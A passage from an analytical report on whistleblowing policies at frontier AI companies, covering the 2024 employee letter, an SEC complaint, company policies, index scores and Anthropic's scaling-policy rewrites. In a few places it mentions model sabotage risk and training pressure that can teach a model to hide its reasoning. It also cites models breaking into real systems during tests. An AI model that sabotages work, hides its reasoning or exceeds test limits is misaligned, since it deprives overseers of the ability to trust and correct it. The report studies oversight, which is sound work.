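| Reply | None required | Acknowledgement within two working days and a substantive answer, normally within 30 to 60 |

Including former employees matters because people often speak more freely after they leave, and seven of the 11 OpenAI signers had already left the company. A former diplomat can write to a newspaper, subject to the rules on classified information, but the State Department does not have to reply to her.

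The Dissent Channel relies on the people who know a dissenter's name to protect it. The director of the Policy Planning Staff told The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that people who write dissent messages could choose to have their identity protected. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* makes ambassadors responsible for shielding users from reprisal, even users who criticise the ambassador. The word "verifiably" in the letter's second principle presumably means that staff should be able to check for themselves that nobody can identify them. The dispute over the exit agreements had given the signers reason to want more than a promise of anonymity.

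The letter does not ask companies to reply to employees who raise concerns. A company could adopt all four principles, deliver an employee's concern to every recipient, and never tell the employee whether anyone had read it. Anonymity does not explain this omission, because a hotline can carry messages both ways without revealing the employee's name.

The gap also makes the fourth principle harder to apply. An employee may publish confidential information without reprisal only "after other processes have failed", but the signers did not define failure or say who decides when it has happened. Because there is no deadline for a substantive answer, she has to decide for herself how many weeks of silence amount to failure, and her employer may well disagree. A deadline would at least let her point to a missed date or a poor reply.

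### How companies and critics responded

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Her statement did not commit the company to any of the letter's four principles. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had already withdrawn most of its non-disparagement agreements, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that the company had created a hotline for anonymous concerns. The week before the letter, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies on reporting concerns.

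Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made the sharpest criticism of the letter. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist, but argued that leaks of confidential information from frontier AI companies could themselves be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they chose. He would have preferred a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

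That alternative is close to the third principle. It would let the researcher in Case A say publicly that her company's tests are weak, but almost all of her evidence is confidential, so the company could deny the charge and outsiders could not tell who was right. Achiam also overlooked the limits in the fourth principle, which requires staff to try an adequate internal process first if there is one. But in June 2024 the signers did not think one existed. His objection has some merit for the period before companies built one, because staff would have been free to go public immediately and the letter is unclear about how much confidential information they could disclose.

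Achiam also feared that product teams would lose trust in safety researchers and stop inviting them to sensitive meetings if those researchers might block a launch or attack it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues often asked for her views on ethical problems before a launch, knowing she might delay it, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She also mentioned Anthropic's anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its scaling policy. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but it is little evidence of how her colleagues would treat someone they expected to publish confidential documents later.

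Thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He argued that in an extreme case, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he distinguished being fired from being sued, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue people for sounding the alarm. According to him, Saunders and Ziegler saw the right to go public mainly as a way to make companies build a proper internal process, which the companies might otherwise have little reason to do.

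Platformer complained that the signers offered few specifics. In the accompanying New York Times story, Kokotajlo's one concrete allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Outsiders could not tell whether staff were forbidden to describe a serious danger or had none to describe.

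Reports can also lack context, and anonymity makes that harder to fix. The researcher in Case A may not know that another team ran a longer test the following week, and an outside expert who cannot question her may have to ask the company for the missing context.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more OpenAI whistleblowers also filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It became public on 13 July through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), which had obtained a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements:

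- did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC from the ban on disparagement
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff keep the agreements themselves confidential
- made staff give up the financial awards that the law offers to whistleblowers

Companies may not obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. According to Legal Dive, the agency can act even if a company has never enforced an unlawful agreement. Legal Dive cited a $10 million fine against the investment firm D.E. Shaw for confidentiality terms with no exception for SEC whistleblowers.

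The 2024 exit release only partly supports the complaint. It required employees to keep its terms secret, and its ban on disparagement had no specific exception for the SEC. But another paragraph preserved the employee's right to give information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the claim about prior consent, at least for people who signed that version. The release also made employees waive any money they might recover through an agency's case, though it is less clear that the waiver covered an award paid by the SEC itself. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may have been stricter.

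Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn Attorney for Confidential AI Whistleblower*, said his firm had asked for an investigation of the agreements and any misconduct that staff had been too intimidated to disclose. The agreements were the stronger part of the case because the SEC can punish a company for deterring reports to it, but has no general authority to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

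OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This left open whether the earlier agreements had been lawful. Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC would not tell Legal Dive whether it had received a complaint.

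On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman, citing both the open letter and the complaint. Grassley (2024) requested copies of the revised agreements and asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. His staff had requested the agreements in July but had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Altman replied on X that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used.

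## How do AI companies' whistleblowing policies handle a safety concern?

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, four months after the open letter, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Staff can use the new policy to object to a decision that broke no rule, but OpenAI promises them less than it promises someone who reports misconduct. Most of its competitors have published too little for outsiders to make the same comparison.

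### A misconduct report at OpenAI

At OpenAI, misconduct includes fraud, harassment and deliberate breaches of the company's AI safety policies. An employee can report it to her manager, HR, the legal department, security investigators or the Compliance team. She can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Under the current policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to an investigation team. If the allegation is serious, it may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

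OpenAI's investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI does not specify who that manager would be if the complaint were about the chief executive. Barring extenuating circumstances, OpenAI updates the employee within 30 days of her report, though the investigation may take longer. It also tells her when it has resolved the issue.

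### A safety concern at OpenAI

OpenAI wants staff to raise most safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research or launches, because people need a lot of context to judge those concerns. An employee who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs.

Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It does not carry out a formal investigation, and its main task is to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and stop there. It may also send the concern to:

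- senior leadership
- the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on the risks of OpenAI's models
- the Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors

At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes to the board. The company has not set a level of danger at which Compliance must send it there, and the employee cannot insist on it. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies, OpenAI listed board members or a board committee among the possible recipients of a report. But its published policy doesn't tell staff how to contact them directly.

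Compliance's choice of recipient matters because OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommended removing. A concern that goes only to the group can therefore end up back with the executives who approved the launch. The board committee is the only body on the list that sits above those executives.

Only the policy's misconduct section includes a conflict-of-interest check and deadlines for acknowledgement and a first update. Someone who raises a safety concern can expect "timely consideration" and a message when the review is over.

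OpenAI has a reasonable case for not investigating every safety concern. An investigation is meant to establish what somebody did, and a researcher who thinks a safeguard is too weak may not be accusing anyone. Her colleagues might be less open with her if each technical disagreement led to interviews and a case file. But this doesn't explain the lack of deadlines or a conflict check. OpenAI could promise an answer within 30 days, from someone who had no part in the disputed decision, without treating anyone as a suspect.

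### Case A under OpenAI's policy

At OpenAI, the researcher in Case A could certainly raise her doubts about the biological weapons test as a safety concern. The policy lists gaps in launch processes and insufficient safeguards as examples of such concerns, and she has already tried ordinary discussion.

She writes to Compliance, whose staff probably know little about biology, so they consult experts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can consult its own AI experts on such reports, with safeguards for confidentiality. Few people at any company understand this kind of test, and some of them will have designed it or approved the result. The policy does not bar those people from advising on the complaint.

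Compliance then asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The executives had the authority to approve the launch and had heard the objection, so Compliance could properly conclude that OpenAI had followed its process and close the matter without anyone deciding whether the test was good enough.

Her best chance is to argue that the executives lacked sufficient information. They may have known that the model had passed but not that the testers had never given it the search tools customers would have. Compliance would then have a reason to send the concern higher. If the executives knew about the missing tools and accepted the risk anyway, she cannot make this argument. The review is therefore better suited to dangers that leaders have missed than to those they have knowingly accepted.

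Even a successful complaint might come too late, since OpenAI does not promise to delay a launch or withdraw a model during the review.

OpenAI has since added a process for a different problem, models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published in September 2026, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. This should help an employee who has seen a model do something alarming. The researcher in Case A has not seen this, and her complaint is that the test was too weak to reveal such behavior.

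### What changed after 2024

Under its 2024 policy, OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct but referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. The objection raised by the researcher in Case A would have gone back to the people who had just rejected it. Under the current policy, it would at least go through Compliance, which can take it to the board.

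OpenAI also used to ask staff not to review or investigate a concern themselves. That could have discouraged the researcher from running the longer test herself, which would have been the best way to support her case. The 2026 policy does not repeat the request.

For Case B, in which the company skipped a required test, the older policy may have been better. Its list of concerns to report included violations of company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. Unlike the current policy, it did not distinguish deliberate violations from accidental ones. An employee who found that OpenAI had skipped a test by mistake could therefore have made a stronger claim to an investigation in 2024. The claim would still have been uncertain, because OpenAI said its investigations covered breaches of the law and the employee handbook, and the handbook is not public.

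AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the revision more favourably. AIWI had assessed the 2024 policy with outside whistleblowing specialists and sent OpenAI's leadership 13 recommendations. In a preliminary review, it found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may have had little influence on the changes.

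AIWI had objected to the legal department's control of the old process because a company's lawyers have a duty to the company rather than to the employee who comes to them. It still could not tell how independent Compliance was of the lawyers, HR or the executives. It found no right of appeal, and no way for an employee who disagreed with the outcome to take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee herself. OpenAI had also not committed to measuring how well the system worked or to reporting regularly on its use to the board, staff or the public.

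An appeal would be especially valuable in Case A, because a poor judgement about the quality of a test usually comes to light only if a second person who understands the subject reviews it. By contrast, if an investigator wrongly concludes that a test took place, somebody can later find that the records are missing.

An escalation route matters most for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks. AIWI warned that well-informed staff might avoid OpenAI's channel, particularly for these reports, if the company did not address AIWI's doubts about independence, accountability and legal force.

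### What other companies publish

AIWI could make these criticisms because OpenAI had published its policy. AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which has more than 35 signatories, asks other frontier AI companies to do the same. AIWI grades companies on three levels of openness. A company at Level 0 discloses little beyond having a policy. At Level 1, outsiders can read the policy and see how the process works. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as how many reports the company received and what happened to the people who made them. AIWI placed OpenAI at Level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral at Level 0.

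AIWI argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy does not hurt a company competitively, because the policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. Some companies were supportive, but one responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. AIWI acknowledges that a published policy can still be bad, and that companies often publish only after a scandal. It counts OpenAI among these companies because of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

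Anthropic has published its policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but keeps its general whistleblowing policy internal. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, it still found no public whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders know about these three companies' whistleblowing systems mostly from codes of conduct and from the institute's surveys, in which companies mainly choose from set answers.

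Google DeepMind's staff fall under Google's code of conduct, which lists where they can raise a concern and forbids retaliation. Google told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it also had several internal policies on whistleblowing. It said it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90. It said staff could take the matter to its leadership and to regulators or other outsiders if it missed a deadline. It also said that its policy covered credible safety concerns even when no rule might have been broken, and that its whistleblowing function included AI experts and had money to hire others without management's approval.

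As described, this process would suit the researcher in Case A better than OpenAI's, because she would have a deadline and an expert who might not work for the people she was criticising. But outsiders cannot check whether the internal policies match the answers, or whether technical disagreements have the same deadlines as allegations of fraud.

Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available to its staff but not to the public. In 2026 it told the institute that it was developing a further procedure for reports of catastrophic danger or of noncompliance with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. These reports would go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance function. This would guarantee that some senior people read each concern, which OpenAI's policy does not guarantee. But the Chief AI Officer presumably oversees much of the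 work that the reports would criticise, and Meta did not mention sending them to the board.

**xAI** has stated publicly that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. In the 2025 survey, it said its internal policy covered violations of law, but it did not select the options for breaches of its own safety framework or for other safety concerns. The policy would apparently not cover the researcher's concern in Case A unless the law required a better test, or the concern in Case B unless skipping the test was illegal. xAI also said that it had no set deadlines, and it did not respond to the 2026 survey.

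The institute found even less from the other companies it examined. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations of the law or company policy to a compliance officer. Mistral has said it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy. The institute found no public policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing.

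### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute also scores the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. It took most of the items from an international standard, guidelines for businesses and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, whistleblower protections, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. A company's total is the average of its five group scores, subject to rounding. The scorers rely on public documents and survey answers, and give zero for any item they have no information on.

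The Future of Life Institute put Google slightly ahead in December 2025. Anthropic led the next edition, in July 2026.

| Company | What the public can read | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
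| xAI | Brief public statement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Brief public statement | not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although the Integrity Line allows it and the institute had given OpenAI full marks for the same item in 2025. Full marks again would have raised OpenAI's total to about 5.6, level with Google's.

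The institute and AIWI also disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate route for complaints about senior executives. The institute gave it ten out of ten, while AIWI listed such a route as missing from the policy. AIWI's reading fits the published text better. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer that reports can go to the board.

Google's score rose by 0.7 between the two editions, although Google told the institute in 2026 that its whistleblowing policy had not changed since the previous year. At least some of the increase must therefore reflect a different reading of the same evidence. For example, Google's mark for adequately resourced investigators rose from five to ten.

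Meta's score more than doubled, probably in large part because it answered the institute's survey in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond in 2025. Its 2026 answers let the scorers give marks for features they had not known about, so the policy itself may have changed little.

Companies' survey answers can also overstate their protections. The institute asked whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and campaign groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection but noted that its policy specifically protected reports to government agencies, which is much narrower. Its published policy also lists unauthorised media leaks as misconduct. The discrepancy is visible because OpenAI's policy is public, but nobody outside Google can check Google's answers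 in the same way.

### From policy to practice

Even an accurate score describes only what a company has promised. The scorers don't see case files, so they can't tell how long employees waited for a reply or whether Compliance has ever sent a concern to the board. The institute therefore assesses each company's reporting culture and track record separately, using evidence such as known cases and departures over safety. It considered Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by suppressing dissent. Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir, and she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

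Two reports about OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raise similar doubts. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI's policy recommends this kind of ordinary discussion as a first step. If leaders ignored those warnings, as the headline alleges, the policy's formal channels matter much more.

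A few days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The researchers denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and one said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who leads AIWI, and two co-authors treated the dismissals as evidence against letting AI companies regulate themselves. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation and counts mishandling restricted data as misconduct, so it would get the same score whichever account is right.

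Employees may also avoid a channel even if the written policy seems good. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. AIWI has not said how common such views are, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. Still, this kind of fear would keep employees from reporting concerns through the system without affecting any score.

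Companies could answer some of these questions by publishing figures such as how many reports they receive, how long they take to resolve them, and how many of the people who made reports still work there a year later. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases. In the institute's 2026 index, all nine AI companies scored zero for tracking how well their systems work.

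## What happens when staff report that a company broke its own scaling policy?

Because of scaling policies, staff can now report a company for breaking a safety promise even when it may not have broken any law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary and deals with legal duties, such as those under the California AI safety law SB 53, in separate documents. If the company skips a test that only the RSP requires, it has broken a promise to the public but perhaps no legal duty. Unless a law also covers the test, only people who work for the company have a duty to investigate.

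Anthropic has published a procedure specifically for staff reports that it broke its scaling policy, whereas OpenAI lists breaches of its Preparedness Framework among general safety concerns. Anthropic's staff had an anonymous hotline by June 2024, but the company did not publish the rules behind it until December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), no other major AI company had published a whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Anthropic revised the rules in February 2026 and published the new version in March.

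### The Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, a report of noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The officer oversees the policy, interprets unclear wording, and proposes changes to it. He also approves decisions to develop or release models, so he may receive a complaint about a launch he approved.

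Giving one person all these jobs can get a breach fixed quickly. The officer knows the policy and the models, so if a team has forgotten a test, he can order it the same afternoon. An outside investigator might need weeks to understand what was missing. But this works only if the officer didn't already know about the breach. If he knew about the missing test and let the launch go ahead, acting on the report means finding fault with his own decision. He could also settle the matter by ruling that the policy never required the test. The State Department's Inspector General doesn't have this conflict because he did not make the policy, though he knows less about foreign policy than the diplomats he investigates.

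### From a question to an investigation

Under the February 2026 version of the noncompliance policy, an employee who is unsure whether something breaks the RSP can ask informally without starting an investigation. Many apparent breaches probably have an innocent explanation, such as a test result filed in the wrong place, and people may be more willing to ask a question than to make an accusation. But a worried employee may believe she has reported a problem when nobody has a duty to look into it.

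A staff member starts the formal process by sending an email or using a hotline run by an outside company. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee described an earlier version of the hotline that let people upload documents and gave them a password for logging in later to exchange messages. Anyone with the link could open the site, so staff could use it from a personal computer or after leaving the company.

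Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team sorts incoming reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer then investigates, unless the reporter has named another senior leader to do it. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires that staff can choose at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic must document each report and its findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. This makes it harder to hide a complaint by dismissing it, although a quarterly update could reduce a long and careful report to one line. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may choose to tell the public.

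The version published in December 2025 gave the officer more control. He decided whether to investigate, and a report about him went to Anthropic's President, Daniela Amodei. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, which made this route awkward for anyone who thought he and the officer had broken the policy together. In the online discussion, someone asked for a way to reach a director other than the Amodeis, and the Anthropic employee said he would suggest it. Under the current RSP, a board member receives the report, but that member does not have to be independent of management.

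Neither version gives Anthropic a deadline for answering the reporter or lets her appeal. Anthropic promises in the RSP to investigate "promptly", which is hard to enforce. OpenAI at least sets a target for acknowledging misconduct reports, as the State Department does for dissent messages.

### Case B at Anthropic

In Case B, the company released a model without running a biological weapons test that its scaling policy required. Anthropic designed its procedure for this sort of complaint. The researcher can first ask informally whether the results exist. If nobody can produce them, she files a report and names an executive who had no part in the launch to review it. That person checks the records and confirms that the test is missing.

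What happens next depends on whether the missing test involves a material safety risk, but nobody can know how dangerous the model is until somebody runs the test. If Anthropic assumes the model is safe because the previous one was, the board may not hear about the breach until the next quarterly update. By then, customers could have been using the model for nearly three months. A sensible investigator would treat the missing test as material until the results came in, but the RSP does not require this.

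Anthropic's current policy also may not contain the promise that Case B assumes. The RSP commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Each report must include test results for the models it covers. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But the RSP does not require a particular test before every launch. For a modest upgrade, Anthropic could reply that the results were not due until the next Risk Report.

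Outside reviewers might also catch a skipped step. About once a year, Anthropic has to commission a review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer could find a missing document without any employee having to accuse a colleague, though perhaps many months after the launch.

### Case A at Anthropic

The researcher in Case A thinks the company's test was too weak. The noncompliance policy does not cover her complaint, because the company ran the test and broke no rule. Of the other channels Anthropic (2025) described, the forum for suggesting safety improvements fits her case better than the emergency system for harmful uses of its products. But Anthropic's description includes no promise that anyone with power over the launch will read what she posts.

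She has a better chance when Anthropic drafts its next Risk Report. The company must ask staff for comments, especially on weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Those comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report, and to the board afterwards. Her objection that the testers never gave the model the search tools customers will have is the kind of comment this process should attract. It may reach the board in her own words, which she could not count on at OpenAI, where Compliance decides whether the board hears a safety concern.

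Nobody is required to answer her, though. Risk Reports do not come with every launch, so she may also be commenting on a model that has been on sale for months.

She would have grounds for a noncompliance report if the published Risk Report made the test sound stronger than it was, because the RSP commits Anthropic to being candid in its Risk Reports. Her complaint would be about the description of the test, so Anthropic could resolve it by correcting the description without changing the test.

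### What is known about use

Anthropic has not published a count of noncompliance reports. The closest thing to a figure is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or its supporting documents. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy "related to sabotage risks or mitigations". This answer does not cover reports about biological weapons, security or late paperwork, so it does not show that Anthropic received no noncompliance reports at all.

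METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with staff who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on how the models wrote out their reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with access had prompted Anthropic to correct an error that no noncompliance report had raised. Probably nobody had broken a rule, which is a good reason not to rely only on a channel for reporting rule-breaking.

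METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers a later model, does not mention noncompliance reports. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, sent Anthropic questions after it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk.

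A low number of reports would not necessarily mean that the channel had failed. The employee who described the hotline said he would normally post a concern in the relevant Slack channel, and that colleagues occasionally did this to check small points. He was confident that Anthropic would welcome more serious concerns too. However, he was defending his employer in public, and staff who feel free to post on Slack have less need of an anonymous hotline than those who don't.

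Anthropic has found some breaches itself. On the page where it logs changes to the RSP, Anthropic (2026) still carries a list of four shortfalls from October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in a test of how well models work on their own without updating the policy, as an ambiguous passage may have required.
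- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. It began tracking gaps like the missing techniques. In the other three cases it changed the policy by extending the deadline to six months, clarifying the ambiguous passage, and noting that it could not yet measure the safety margin with confidence. It had reasons for these changes, including the rushed tests that the short deadline had caused. Still, an employee who had reported the late tests would have seen the company respond by giving itself more time.

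A much larger gap became public in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the logging, so nobody could spot misuse without searching the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually did so and found no clearly concerning misuse.

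For most of that time, the RSP allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, as long as Anthropic controlled their access and monitored what they did. Nobody monitored the contractors, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. An engineer who noticed the setting in 2025 would have had strong grounds for a noncompliance report. The Next Web does not mention anyone making one, perhaps because nobody who understood the policy knew about the setting.

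### When the company rewrites the standard

An investigator has to compare what the company did with the version of the RSP in force at the time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a new version, which takes effect if the board approves it. If the new version lowers a standard, an employee who thinks the old one was right can still disagree with the change, but she can no longer report noncompliance when the company falls below the old standard.

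In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and turned its more ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Some firm promises remain. For example, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But a model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has dramatically sped up AI progress, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar.

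The table shows how Anthropic would probably have to treat five complaints under the old and new texts.

| Complaint | Before the rewrite | Under the July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released a model without reducing its risks to an acceptable level | Noncompliance | Usually dissent |
| It dropped its existing safeguards against biological weapons without an equally strong replacement | Noncompliance | Noncompliance |
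| A test for a dangerous ability was too weak | Noncompliance if the testers made less effort than a real attacker would | Mostly dissent, because the RSP promises "significant effort" but sets no standard |
| It missed one of its published safety goals | The RSP did not require such goals | Dissent, unless it failed to disclose the miss |
| It went seven months without publishing a Risk Report | The RSP did not require Risk Reports | Noncompliance |

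Staff can therefore report some breaches that they couldn't before. But most of the new duties concern publishing and explaining, and the main duty removed was a limit on what the company may release. Before the rewrite, the researcher in Case A might have been able to file a noncompliance report if she could show that a real attacker would have tried harder than the testers did.

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of the danger of pausing alone. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and that it could not specify in advance which tests would settle whether a model was dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee who helped to devise these policies in 2023, explains that one original aim was to make companies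 work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic now hopes to keep up that pressure by setting public goals and grading itself against them.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. METR pointed out that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them at first thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, or probably would be able to within three months. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though they may simply have misunderstood the question. Either way, an employee who reported that Anthropic had ignored a crossed threshold would have been challenging a judgement, and interpreting the policy is the Responsible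 Scaling Officer's job.

Critics saw the rewrite itself as a breach. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Responding to similar criticism, the Anthropic employee who had described the hotline said that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. His examples of a serious violation included knowingly misleading readers of a Risk Report, and going ahead on the grounds that rivals' models were dangerous anyway, without the approvals the RSP requires for that argument.

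He is right about what an investigator could find. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and published the result. Critics complain that people expected Anthropic to keep its promise even when that became difficult, and nobody is responsible for considering that complaint under the noncompliance policy.

Smaller edits have a similar effect. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first released a model under its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. An employee who thought the company was vulnerable to such an insider could then object to the standard but could not report a violation of it. A year later, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from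 models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can stand in for scarce human experts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

These changes may be improvements. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies will never write strict rules if they can't later relax them. But he now expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured the old threshold, even at some loss to themselves, especially when a launch is pending.

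An edit to the policy can also reduce the number of people able to notice a breach. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular security clearance. Now it has to show the complete report to at least 200 people, and everyone else with that clearance gets a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, which are ordinary reasons for limiting access. But the material it may withhold includes information relevant to how dangerous the models are.

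### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

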